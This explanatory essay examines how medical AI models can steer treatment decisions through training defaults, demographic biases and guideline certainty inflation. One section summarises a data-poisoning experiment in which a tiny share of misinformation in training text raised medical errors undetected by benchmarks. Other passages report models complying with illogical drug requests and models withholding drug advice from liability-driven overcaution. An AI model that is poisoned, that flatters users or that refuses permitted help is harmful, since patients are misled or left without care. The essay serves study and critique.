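# How medical AI models can steer patients' preferences and physicians' decisions, and why the influence is hard to track

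## What does it mean for a medical AI model to steer a decision?

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write responses to what users type. Doctors use them to look up treatments, and patients use them to understand symptoms, test results and the options a doctor has offered. Most concerns about their safety in medicine involve mistakes, such as inventing a drug interaction or missing a heart attack. But a model can also influence care without making a mistake, by consistently favoring the same kind of option when several are acceptable.

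Steering is a systematic shift of decisions toward one option, caused by the adviser rather than by the patient's facts or wishes. A company that paid for favourable answers would be steering on purpose, while a model trained on far more text about surgery than about waiting might steer unintentionally. Advice is directional if it consistently leans one way, for example toward tests and away from drugs, even when each answer is defensible. Directional advice steers decisions only if people follow it, so a claim of steering needs evidence both that the advice leans and that people follow it.

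### Errors and leans

A pharmacist can catch a tenfold overdose in a single answer by comparing it with the correct dose. A model's tendency to favor one reasonable option over another is harder to detect. If a model recommends a scan for a patient with back pain, that answer alone raises no suspicion, because many good doctors would have ordered the same scan. The tendency becomes visible only when someone compares a few hundred such answers and finds that nearly all of them recommend a scan, in cases where doctors would have disagreed with each other.

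Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarised a comparison of recommendations by language models and physicians. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that the models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians recommended. The ratio doesn't show how many of the extra tests were useful, and some may have been errors. But it does show a tendency towards more expensive care, which would have been hard to see in any single answer.

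Leans matter most in preference-sensitive decisions, which are choices between medically acceptable options where the best choice depends on what the patient values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-Sensitive Care* applies the term to treatments with serious trade-offs affecting how well or how long a patient lives, and gives early-stage breast cancer as an example. The evidence on survival for that disease is quite good, but it does not settle which treatment a particular woman should have.

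Research on choices of this sort shows how easily they move. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, an article in the BMJ, cites several results:

- Among patients with benign prostate disease, 40% fewer preferred surgery once they knew the risk of sexual dysfunction.
- In a British randomised trial, women with abnormal menstrual bleeding received a decision aid (material that sets out the options and their likely results) and an interview about their preferences. The rate of surgery fell from 48% to 38%.
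- In a Toronto trial, a decision aid cut the preference for surgery among patients with stable angina, a form of chest pain, from 75% to 58%.

The diseases and the operations were the same throughout, but how much the patients knew changed, and in the British trial an interviewer had also helped them work out what they wanted. Choices shifted by 10 percentage points in that trial and by 17 in Toronto, presumably toward what the patients cared about. A model that supplies lopsided information could shift choices away from what patients care about in the same way.

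### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Option A gives 90% survival and a 40% risk of a lasting side effect. Option B gives 85% survival and a 5% risk of the same side effect. A model could report all four figures correctly and the patient would still be one number short, because the choice also depends on how bad the side effect would be for this person. Call that number d, and put it on the same scale as survival, so that 0 means no loss at all and 1 means as bad as death. Then:

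- value of A = 0.90 − 0.40d
- value of B = 0.85 − 0.05d

A comes out ahead only when 0.05 is greater than 0.35d, which means when d is below 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. In terms of people, if 100 patients take A instead of B, five more survive and 35 more have the side effect. That is seven side effects for each extra survivor, and whether the exchange is a good one is not a medical fact. (The sum counts the side effect even in patients who die. Counting it only in survivors moves the threshold to about 0.16.)

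| d, the patient's loss from the side effect | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.850 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.848 | A |
| 0.14 (the threshold) | 0.843 | 0.843 | neither |
| 0.30 | 0.780 | 0.835 | B |

The method comes from medical decision analysis, a field that dates from the 1950s. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes the field's central step as separating the probability of each outcome from its utility, the value someone places on it. The review also describes how researchers measure utilities. In the "standard gamble", a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that brings normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person has no preference, and d, the loss of utility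 from the condition, is then 1 − p. A patient at the threshold, where d is 0.14, would therefore accept up to a 14% chance of death to be rid of the side effect. In the "time trade-off", the same patient would give up about 17 months out of ten years to live the rest without it.

Suppose a model assumes, without disclosing it, that d is 0.05, and therefore recommends A to everyone. The advice is right for patients who would mind the side effect that little. But a patient whose own d is 0.30 loses 0.055 by following it, slightly more than A's entire survival advantage, even though nothing the model told them was false.

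Setting d to the average across patients would probably be better than using an arbitrary value, but the model would still steer everyone to the same option, including patients on the other side of the threshold. Yu and colleagues raise the same problem about utilities from population surveys, which can differ from those of the individual patient a doctor applies them to.

There is also no neutral setting, because any model that names one best option without asking the patient has in effect assumed a range for d. Always choosing the treatment with the best survival, for example, amounts to assuming that d is below 0.14. A model's default value orientation is the weight it gives to goals such as longer life, comfort, autonomy and cost when the patient has stated no preference. A model can avoid relying on this default by asking what the patient prefers, or by explaining that the best choice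 depends on how much the patient would mind the side effect. Even asking leaves the adviser some influence, because people's answers about utilities are sensitive to framing. They may respond differently to "ninety in a hundred survive" and "ten in a hundred die", though both describe the same operation.

Human doctors have defaults too. A surgeon who gives little weight to a side effect will tend to recommend the treatment that causes it. Another surgeon may weigh the side effect differently, so a second opinion has a fair chance of exposing the disagreement, but that chance is smaller if both surgeons consult the same model.

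### The growth-hormone case

Yu and colleagues illustrate the point with growth hormone. They begin with an 8-year-old boy whose treatment is uncontroversial. He is below the 3rd percentile for height, has very little growth hormone and carries a rare mutation that explains why. Their hard case is a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile, with no known cause for his short stature and no delay in his bone age. His growth hormone peaks at 8 on a stimulation test. The usual American cut-off for a normal result is 10, and many other countries use 7, so whether he counts as deficient depends partly on where he lives.

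The disagreement about the boy is at least as much about values as about thresholds. An endocrinologist might weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against a good chance of little or no extra height. The boy might think even a possible 2 cm is worth it. His insurer and the drug's manufacturer have their own views.

The researchers gave this case to GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that period, and told it to take the part of the treating physician, then the insurance company, then the boy's parents. In the physician's role, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone. In the insurer's role, according to the account in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), it produced a scientifically grounded case for refusing to pay. The boy's age, height and test results were identical each time. This is a simple form of paired test, in which someone asks the same question twice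 with one element changed, so that any difference in the answers is due to that element. (One caveat is that models can vary from run to run, so a careful test repeats each version many times.)

This demonstration used one case and one model, now an old one, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. GPT-4 also did exactly what the researchers told it to do, and I think a doctor who asks for the insurer's view and gets it has not been steered. The problem arises when the person reading the answer did not write the instruction. Hospitals, insurers and app makers can build a model into a product with standing instructions that the user never sees, and the resulting advice would look as well reasoned as GPT-4's did in either role.

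Yu and colleagues note that without an assigned role, GPT-4 would still have had a default recommendation for the 14-year-old, which would have come from its training.

### Where a lean can enter

Medical software contained value judgements well before language models. Yu and colleagues give the example of eGFR, an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and helps determine who can receive a kidney transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate against the gold-standard measurement. Critics argued that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants and that it treated race as biology, and a national task force eventually recommended a new equation without it. Treating accuracy as the only goal was a value judgement. Critics could identify the term they objected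 to because the equation was public and had only a few terms, but nobody can do that with a language model, which may have hundreds of billions of internal numbers.

Developers set a language model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. What it learns about medicine depends on what people wrote and what the developers kept or removed. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In one common version, people write example answers for it to imitate, other people rank its attempts, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rank highly. The group doing this can be small. Yu and colleagues mention InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for which the company used about 40 contractors.

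According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians gave feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times, and this shaped, among other things, how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. In an emergency, how urgently to encourage this is more or less a purely medical question, but in milder cases it involves a trade-off between missed illness and needless appointments, which people weigh differently.

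In retrieval, the software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as a basis for its answer. OpenEvidence, a popular American service for clinicians, does this with curated sources, which it cites, according to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that the service is free to clinicians, makes its money from drug and device advertising, and licenses content from leading journals. Retrieval lets readers check an answer against its sources, but the choice of those sources is another possible source of bias.

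A medical model may draw on clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations on care that a medical society or public body publishes after reviewing the evidence. The panel that writes a guideline usually grades each recommendation as strong or weak, to indicate how widely it should apply, and grades the quality of the evidence separately. Patients' values should often count for a lot in decisions where the recommendation is weak. If a model repeats the recommendation without the word "weak", it turns a suggestion into an instruction. This is certainty inflation, which means presenting a weak or poorly supported recommendation in the language of a firm one.

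### How many people ask

The best figures on clinicians' use of AI come from a study of OpenEvidence that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the study covered about 950,000 American clinicians and 270 million queries over two and a half years. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions.

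The kinds of questions physicians ask matter more for steering than the number of questions. According to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian report on the study, 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and management and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Most choices that depend on patients' preferences arise in treatment, whereas a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. The tools have also had less scrutiny on treatment. Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary for French-speaking doctors, notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions.

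The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or what happened to patients, and its categories cannot show how many of the treatment questions had more than one acceptable answer. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. These facts give little reason to doubt the finding that use is very large and has grown very fast.

The numbers for patients are larger still, though they are OpenAI's own. In January 2026, the company counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. Many of these questions must be about diet or sleep, with little at stake. OpenAI executives also say that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving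 deeper into consumer health*. Yet in the July announcement, OpenAI suggests using the model to consider the factors across options a doctor has discussed, which comes close to describing a preference-sensitive decision.

### Three paths to a decision

A model can influence a patient's care through the clinician. A doctor describes a patient, asks what to do and acts on the answer, and the patient may never learn that a model was involved. The safeguard is the doctor's own judgement, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect contrary evidence, weakens it. Psychologists and safety researchers knew of this bias from other kinds of automation long before chatbots. Judgement is also weaker on unfamiliar subjects, which doctors often ask about. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that between 35% and 88% of the questions in the JAMA study,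 depending on specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. An emergency doctor asking about a cancer drug can probably spot a wildly wrong answer, but noticing that the model has favoured one of two reasonable drugs requires a sense of how oncologists usually divide between them.

A model can also influence patients directly, without a clinician involved. A patient might ask whether a symptom needs a doctor, or whether to keep taking a statin, and act on the reply at home. A model that leans toward caution may lead the patient to make an extra appointment, while one that leans the other way may lead the patient not to make one, which would leave no medical record of the decision.

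On the third path, the model influences the patient and the patient influences the clinician. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for preparing for appointments, and an early user quoted in its July announcement credits ChatGPT with "better language to advocate for myself with providers and trainers". This surely helps many patients, since those who arrive knowing what to ask get more from a fifteen-minute visit. But it complicates the definition of steering, which contrasts the adviser's influence with the patient's own wishes. In the worked example, a patient who has spent an evening with a model that describes the side effect as minor may arrive with a d of 0.05, when a week earlier it would have been 0.30. The doctor asks what matters most to the patient, as a good doctor should, hears a clear preference for option A, and has no particular reason to question it.

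## How do training data and safety training shape medical advice?

A model that describes a side effect as minor learned to do so at some stage of its training. The word may have appeared in thousands of drug leaflets in the training data, or the people who rated the model's answers may have preferred a reassuring tone. The finished model looks the same in either case. To prove that one stage of training causes a tendency, researchers have to change only that stage and compare the resulting models. This is expensive, and outsiders can't do it at all with most commercial models, so most studies test finished models and infer the cause.

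### Defaults from ordinary text

A model in pre-training learns to predict the next word, so it picks up how often writers make each choice. Suppose that 70 of every 100 passages about some condition go on to name drug A and the other 30 name drug B. A model that learned this text well would give A a probability of about 0.7. Software that always picks the most likely word would then name A every time, even though writers named it only 70% of the time. Most chatbots add some randomness when they choose words, which softens this effect. Engineers call the amount of randomness the temperature. The model would learn the same probabilities whether writers preferred A because it was the better drug or just because it was older.

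Something like this hardening shows up when models guess a patient's sex. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 case descriptions that left out the patient's sex and asked them to choose male or female. All four labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. Guessing "female" for a rheumatology patient is reasonable, since many of those diseases are more common in women, but the real proportion is nowhere near 100%. The 50 cases were spread over 44 specialties, so each of these results rests on very few cases, which the researchers repeated ten times.

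The researchers then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, using cases that clinicians had written so that sex should make no difference. In 58% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the model, the male and female lists contained different diagnoses. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because the lists diverged further when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random. The four models are now old. It is reasonable to infer that the stereotypes came from the models' training text, but the study did not examine that text.

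Models can also learn past treatment habits from their training data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on how doctors treat pain. In one emergency-department study, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men, although their pain scores were similar. Other studies found that American doctors gave Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than white patients. An early audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, recommended different pain treatment for different combinations of race and gender. Those models had gone through pre-training but not post-training. Young and Matthews conclude that a model can learn the disparity from text alone. This doesn't mean that current models still have it.

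Published mistakes are also hard to remove from a model. Guidelines dropped the race adjustment from the kidney equation in 2021, but the older articles and textbooks that taught it remain, so a model can learn the mistake as well as the correction. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites an experiment in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. According to Young and Matthews, the experimenters asked each model nine questions, five times each, and the models often gave different answers to the same question. A user who asked one of these questions might or might not get a debunked claim.

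Some developers train models on hospital records as well as published text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a small model trained on discharge summaries and clinical notes. It argues that such a model also learns how the institution describes patients, including which patients sound cooperative or difficult.

American sources probably shape models' defaults too, because so much English-language medical writing comes from the United States. The 14-year-old in the growth-hormone case counts as deficient under the usual American cut-off but as normal under the one many other countries use. A model trained mostly on American sources would presumably classify him as deficient unless someone mentioned where he lived. Running the same case twice and changing only the country could test this, but even a clear result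 wouldn't show whether the default came from the training text or from American raters.

### Contaminated text

Training data contains far more text about some medical topics than others. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, counted medical terms in The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. When the training data includes little text about a drug, a few bad passages make up a larger share of that text.

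Alber and colleagues tested the effect of contaminated training data by replacing 0.001%, or one in 100,000, of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the clean version, yet they scored just as well on the standard public benchmarks for medical models. Because the researchers controlled the training text, the experiment is evidence that the misinformation caused the additional errors.

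The benchmarks probably missed the damage because their questions cover all of medicine. If 5 questions in a test of 1,000 concern the affected drug, a model that gets all 5 wrong loses half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for hospitals, concludes from the experiment that benchmark scores cannot be the main signal of safety.

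Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines catching harm with avoiding false alarms, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in five of the statements it flagged was not harmful.

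That would be a useful filter for errors, but it would do little about steering. If a disease has two accepted operations, the database contains both, and a model that always recommended the same one would pass every check. The experiment also did not test whether a similar amount of slanted but accurate text could tilt a model toward one of two acceptable options. This may well be possible, since models learn the same way from true and false sentences, but the amount of text needed could be very different.

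### A rule about drugs and no rule about tests

The people who rank a model's answers in post-training often work from the developer's written guidance. Suppose the guidance is not to recommend specific drugs, and a patient writes that he has had a sore throat for a week. One draft reply names an antibiotic, and another lists possible causes and suggests a throat swab. A rater who follows the guidance chooses the second, and other raters make the same kind of choice in thousands of comparisons about back pain, stomach pain and headaches.

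Before this training, a hypothetical model recommends a drug for 40 of 100 such questions, a test for 40 and neither for 20. The rule removes three quarters of the drug recommendations, leaving 10, and doesn't affect the tests. The ratio of test to drug recommendations therefore rises from one-to-one to four-to-one, although nobody wrote a rule in favour of tests. It rises further if the model replaces some of the deleted drug advice with "ask your doctor for a blood test".

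Developers publish some of their guidance. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The April version of the *Model Spec* (2025) says a model can limit the harm from its mistakes by expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information to decide for themselves. By October, OpenAI had added "controlling side effects" to that list, meaning the side effects of the model's own actions, not of drugs.

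The motive for such caution is partly legal. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the April version lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its objectives. The paper reports that, on medical questions, this version tells models to give information but not definitive advice, and to add a disclaimer directing users to a licensed professional. On mental health, it also tells them not to diagnose or to recommend specific treatments or medications. Chen and colleagues observe that the restrictions cover the actions most likely to get a developer sued. A developer may face a claim if a patient has a bad reaction to a drug taken on a chatbot's advice, whereas the patient or the insurer pays for an unnecessary scan.

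To test whether models from different companies share this tendency, Chen and colleagues gave six widely used models the opening messages that patients had sent to a chatbot in their trial at a Chinese hospital. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each reply by whether it recommended a test or drug and whether it included a caution. Depending on the model, 92% to 99% of the replies that mentioned tests recommended them without any caution, compared with 10% to 56% of the replies that mentioned medications. This is consistent with Xi's comparison, in which models recommended costlier tests and referrals than physicians did.

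Chen and colleagues argue that the wide range for medications reveals design choices. All six models had access to much the same medical evidence, so caution based only on that evidence should not vary fivefold. This is a good argument about the amount of caution, but a weaker one about why every model suggested tests more readily than drugs. Something the models share, such as the text they learned from, could explain that pattern. The difference in medical risk could also explain part of it, since a blood test rarely hurts anyone, whereas a drug can. A cautious doctor answering a stranger's first message would probably also suggest tests before pills.

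Liability also does not explain why the rate differed between models from the same company, since the company faces the same courts for all of them. Some of the range also comes from the counting method. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, and the classification counted this as a recommendation without caution, even though it leaves the decision to the doctor.

A company can also limit its liability without changing what the model recommends. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a lawyer who says that telling users to consult a licensed professional makes it harder for them to sue OpenAI for malpractice. The article is about legal advice, but the reasoning seems to apply to medicine too. When OpenAI updated its usage policies in October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped discussing medical topics.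 The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that the policy's line about advice that "requires a license" was not new, and OpenAI's head of medical AI said that the model could still help people understand such topics. Terms of use set out what customers may rely on, so they are weak evidence of how a company trained its model.

Some published guidance calls for frankness instead. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that Claude can be like a brilliant friend with a doctor's knowledge, who speaks frankly and treats users as adults capable of deciding what is good for them. It also said it may give Claude separate guidelines on medical advice. Chen and colleagues cite another Anthropic statement that Claude includes disclaimers and directs users to healthcare professionals for personal guidance. The Claude model among the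 six they compared also recommended tests far more freely than drugs. Either the call for frankness had little effect on this tendency, or other parts of the training outweighed it.

The pattern in the advice is much better established than its cause. Chen and colleagues inferred from published policies and the models' behaviour that liability-driven training is a plausible mechanism. To settle the question, a developer would need to train two copies of a model that differed only in the rule about recommending drugs, then give both the same patients' messages. Chen and colleagues could not do this with other companies' models.

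Besides caution, raters also tend to reward answers that do what the user asked. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models complied with illogical requests about drugs, including requests for medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. In a preference-sensitive decision, this compliance could favour whichever option the user already had in mind. A model that leans toward tests when a patient asks an open question can therefore lean toward a drug instead if the patient names it as their favourite.

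### The same case with a different patient

Some biases appear only for certain patients. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, tested for them in a study published in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, testing, treatment and mental health evaluation.

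The biggest gap was in recommendations for mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the results, reports that models recommended them at about six to seven times the comparison rate when the label identified the patient as LGBTQIA+. Labels such as Black or unhoused made models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised patients with low incomes to have no further tests. According to the review, these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

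The design shows that the label changed the advice, because nothing else in the case differed, but it doesn't show what in the training made the models react to the label. Copying past practice would explain the income gap fairly well, since richer patients have long had easier access to scans. It doesn't explain the results for Black patients well, because a model that reproduced historical undertreatment would have sent them to urgent care less often, not more. Perhaps the models were trained on many articles about the health risks of disadvantaged groups and treated group membership as a symptom. Post-training that rewarded extra concern for vulnerable people could have had the same effect.

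A newer model, GPT-5, did no better at first. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on it with 500 cases, the same number of labels and an unlabelled version of each case for comparison. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, up from 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. OpenAI had changed a great deal between the two models, so these results can't show which stage of training caused the increase.

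The most careful recent results come from Young and Matthews' audit of pain treatment, published in November 2026. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex, which they either stated outright or implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel showed a difference that remained after statistical correction. They used names to detect models that had learned to be careful only when race is mentioned explicitly, and found no hidden gap. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an earlier evaluation of Chinese models, had found that Alibaba's Qwen model family suggested lower pain medication needs for women. Young and Matthews also tested Qwen models and detected no such difference.

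Young and Matthews did not vary sexual orientation, housing or income, which produced some of the largest gaps in the Mount Sinai results, so their result should not be read as a failed replication of Omar's study. They also cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led models to make harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. The findings suggest that models now handle race and sex more evenly than some other labels, perhaps because developers have worked hardest on those two. But Young and Matthews tested mostly small or older models, and none of the strongest ones of late 2026. Their estimates were also more precise for some outcomes than for others. They could rule out any difference in pain scores larger than one point on a ten-point scale, but in their first study they could not rule out gaps of about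 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

The differences between models were far larger than any between patients. For the same white male patient, the share of responses that chose the high opioid dose ranged from 6% in one configuration to 93% in another. Differences in prompt format and in the software that ran the models contributed to this range, so training doesn't explain all of it. Still, a hospital that switched models could change the opioid advice for every patient, without any patient's race or sex making a detectable difference.

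### Teaching a model one doctor's preferences

If training leaves a model with unwanted defaults, a developer or hospital might try to correct them by showing the model how its own doctors decide. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested a simple version of this. Kohane, a physician at Harvard, went through 200 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a clinic's only free appointment the next day. Three leading models of the time each judged the same pairs three times. The experiment needed one definite set of preferences, so it used Kohane's answers as the standard without assuming they were correct.

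He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the three models started at 0.17. If the model and the doctor each pick either patient about half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, and this score means they agree on roughly 58 or 59 out of 100. On the pairs marked as hard, GPT-4o scored 0.01, so its choices were practically unrelated to the doctor's.

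Kohane then gave each model 100 more pairs with his decisions, told it to treat those decisions as expert opinion, and asked about the original 200 again. He measured the effect with an Alignment Compliance Index, which adds the change in agreement with the doctor to the change in agreement between a model's repeated runs.

| Model | Agreement with the doctor, before and after | Agreement between its own runs, before and after | Index |
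|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17, then 0.26 | −0.14, then 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23, then 0.14 | 0.26, then 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, then 0.05 | 0.09, then −0.16 | −0.37 |

The same examples moved GPT-4o towards the doctor and the other two away. Each model had only three runs, and these varied widely, so the ranking means little, and Kohane warns against using the results to rank the models. The index can also rise when a model agrees less with the doctor. When he told the models to decide by quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines the length and quality of life, GPT-4o achieved the highest index in the study, 1.07, although its agreement with the doctor had fallen from 0.17 to 0.09. Its three runs had become identical, which raises the index.

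In a separate task, Kohane sorted patients into three groups by how serious their illnesses were. Claude matched his priorities perfectly, with a kappa of 1. When he changed the standard to put anyone with eye pain first, Claude's agreement dropped to 0.31 and stayed there even after it saw examples of the new priorities. A model can look well aligned because its defaults happen to match someone's values, then fail to adapt when those values change.

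The models' explanations were no better as a guide. When asked to choose between a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4o prioritised the cancer patient and Gemini prioritised the Alzheimer's patient, but both cited the principle of favouring the worst-off.

In this experiment, Kohane "aligned" the models by putting examples in the prompt, without retraining them. His results therefore show how three models, now long outdated, responded to instructions, and only suggest what further training would do. Later models respond to stated values slightly more reliably. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patients' preferences to two case descriptions and gave them to four newer models. Every model acknowledged the preferences every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale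 of how aggressive the care was, and not always in the direction the patient wanted.

Basu also found that GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive care for the heart patient than for the cancer patient when neither had expressed a preference. Basu used only one case from each specialty, so the gap may reflect those two patients more than the specialties. If the specialties do differ, the gap could have come from the medical text used in training or from the people who rated the answers, but Basu writes that the cause is unknown.

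## What happens when a model follows clinical guidelines?

When nobody can say where a model's default came from, developers can replace it with a published standard by instructing the model to follow clinical practice guidelines or giving it the relevant guideline along with the question. The advice then rests on a named panel's reading of the evidence, which a doctor can look up. But the panel also made value judgements, and the model may repeat the panel's conclusions without the labels that marked them as judgements.

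### How a panel reaches a recommendation

To write a clinical guideline, a medical society or public body chooses a topic and appoints a panel. Most members are specialists in the field, often joined by experts in research methods and sometimes by patients. The panel breaks the topic into questions, gathers the studies on each one, decides how far to trust them and agrees on what to recommend. Membership matters because a panel of surgeons could weigh an operation's side effects differently from a panel of family doctors, even if both read the same trials.

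Many panels use a method called GRADE to grade the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* that a recommendation can be weak because the evidence is thin or because patients differ in what they value. The two grades often differ. Of the 59 recommendations on bowel cancer and polyps in their study, ten were strong despite low-quality evidence, and seven were weak despite moderate- or high-quality evidence.

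The strength of a guideline's recommendation is the grade that matters most for steering patients. Under GRADE, a strong recommendation implies that nearly all informed patients would want the option, and a weak one implies that most would but many would not. Suppose that 95 in 100 patients would choose a strongly recommended option and 60 in 100 would choose a weakly recommended one. An adviser who tells everyone to take the recommended option steers 5 patients against their preference in the first case and 40 in the second.

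The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues American recommendations on screening and prevention, uses letters. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, counted 142 of its recommendations in May 2025:

| Grade | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, with a substantial benefit | 14 |
| B | Recommended, with a moderate or less certain benefit | 40 |
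| C | For selected patients, depending on professional judgement and the patient's wishes | 8 |
| D | Recommended against | 22 |
| I | Too little evidence to weigh benefits and harms | 58 |

The largest group by far is the one in which the Task Force declined to say yes or no.

Panels also set thresholds, which can determine whether a guideline recommends treatment for a particular patient. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of a 36-year-old man with chronic hepatitis B, a raised liver enzyme and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The case was chosen because the World Health Organization set the treatment threshold at 20,000 units in its 2015 guideline and lowered it to 2,000 in 2024. The WHO wrote the new guideline partly to simplify the rules and widen access to treatment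 where health services have few resources. Those are reasonable aims for a population, but this man might still prefer to wait.

Every panel has to imagine a typical patient in this way. Its recommendation can suit most people and still be wrong for someone who minds a side effect much more than they do, like the patient in the earlier worked example.

### Who was on the panel?

Some panel members have financial ties to the companies whose products they assess. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a commentary, cites a review of 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors, 45% of whom had at least one conflict of interest. The proportion ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. In the ten studies that checked for undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received them. According to the commentary, 55 of the 92 American physicians who worked on the 2022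 version of the DSM, psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, had received payments listed in a public database.

A financial tie does not prove that a specialist's judgement shifted, since companies tend to hire the same specialists whom societies want on their panels. It is also hard to tell whether ties influence the studies that panels read. In 132 trials that the commentary describes, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when an investigator had a financial tie. If half the trials without ties had been positive, 78% of those with ties would have been. But companies may simply back the drugs most likely to work. Readers can at least consider a disclosed tie when deciding how much to trust a recommendation.

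A model that repeats a guideline's recommendation passes on whatever influence the panel's financial ties had on it, usually without the disclosure, and may not name the guideline either. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. It used software to turn each of their 32,155 recommendations into a conversation in which a simulated clinician applied it. Eight models read the conversations and identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations, but correctly named only 4% to 30% of the guidelines they came from. A doctor who relies on such a model without retrieval will often learn what a panel advised but not which panel, and so cannot check who sat on it or who paid them.

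The eight models named British, American and WHO guidelines more reliably than most others. Four of them could not name any guideline from a small European society for gut disorders. This suggests that a guideline panel's influence on a model depends partly on how much other people have written about its work, which doesn't show how good its methods are.

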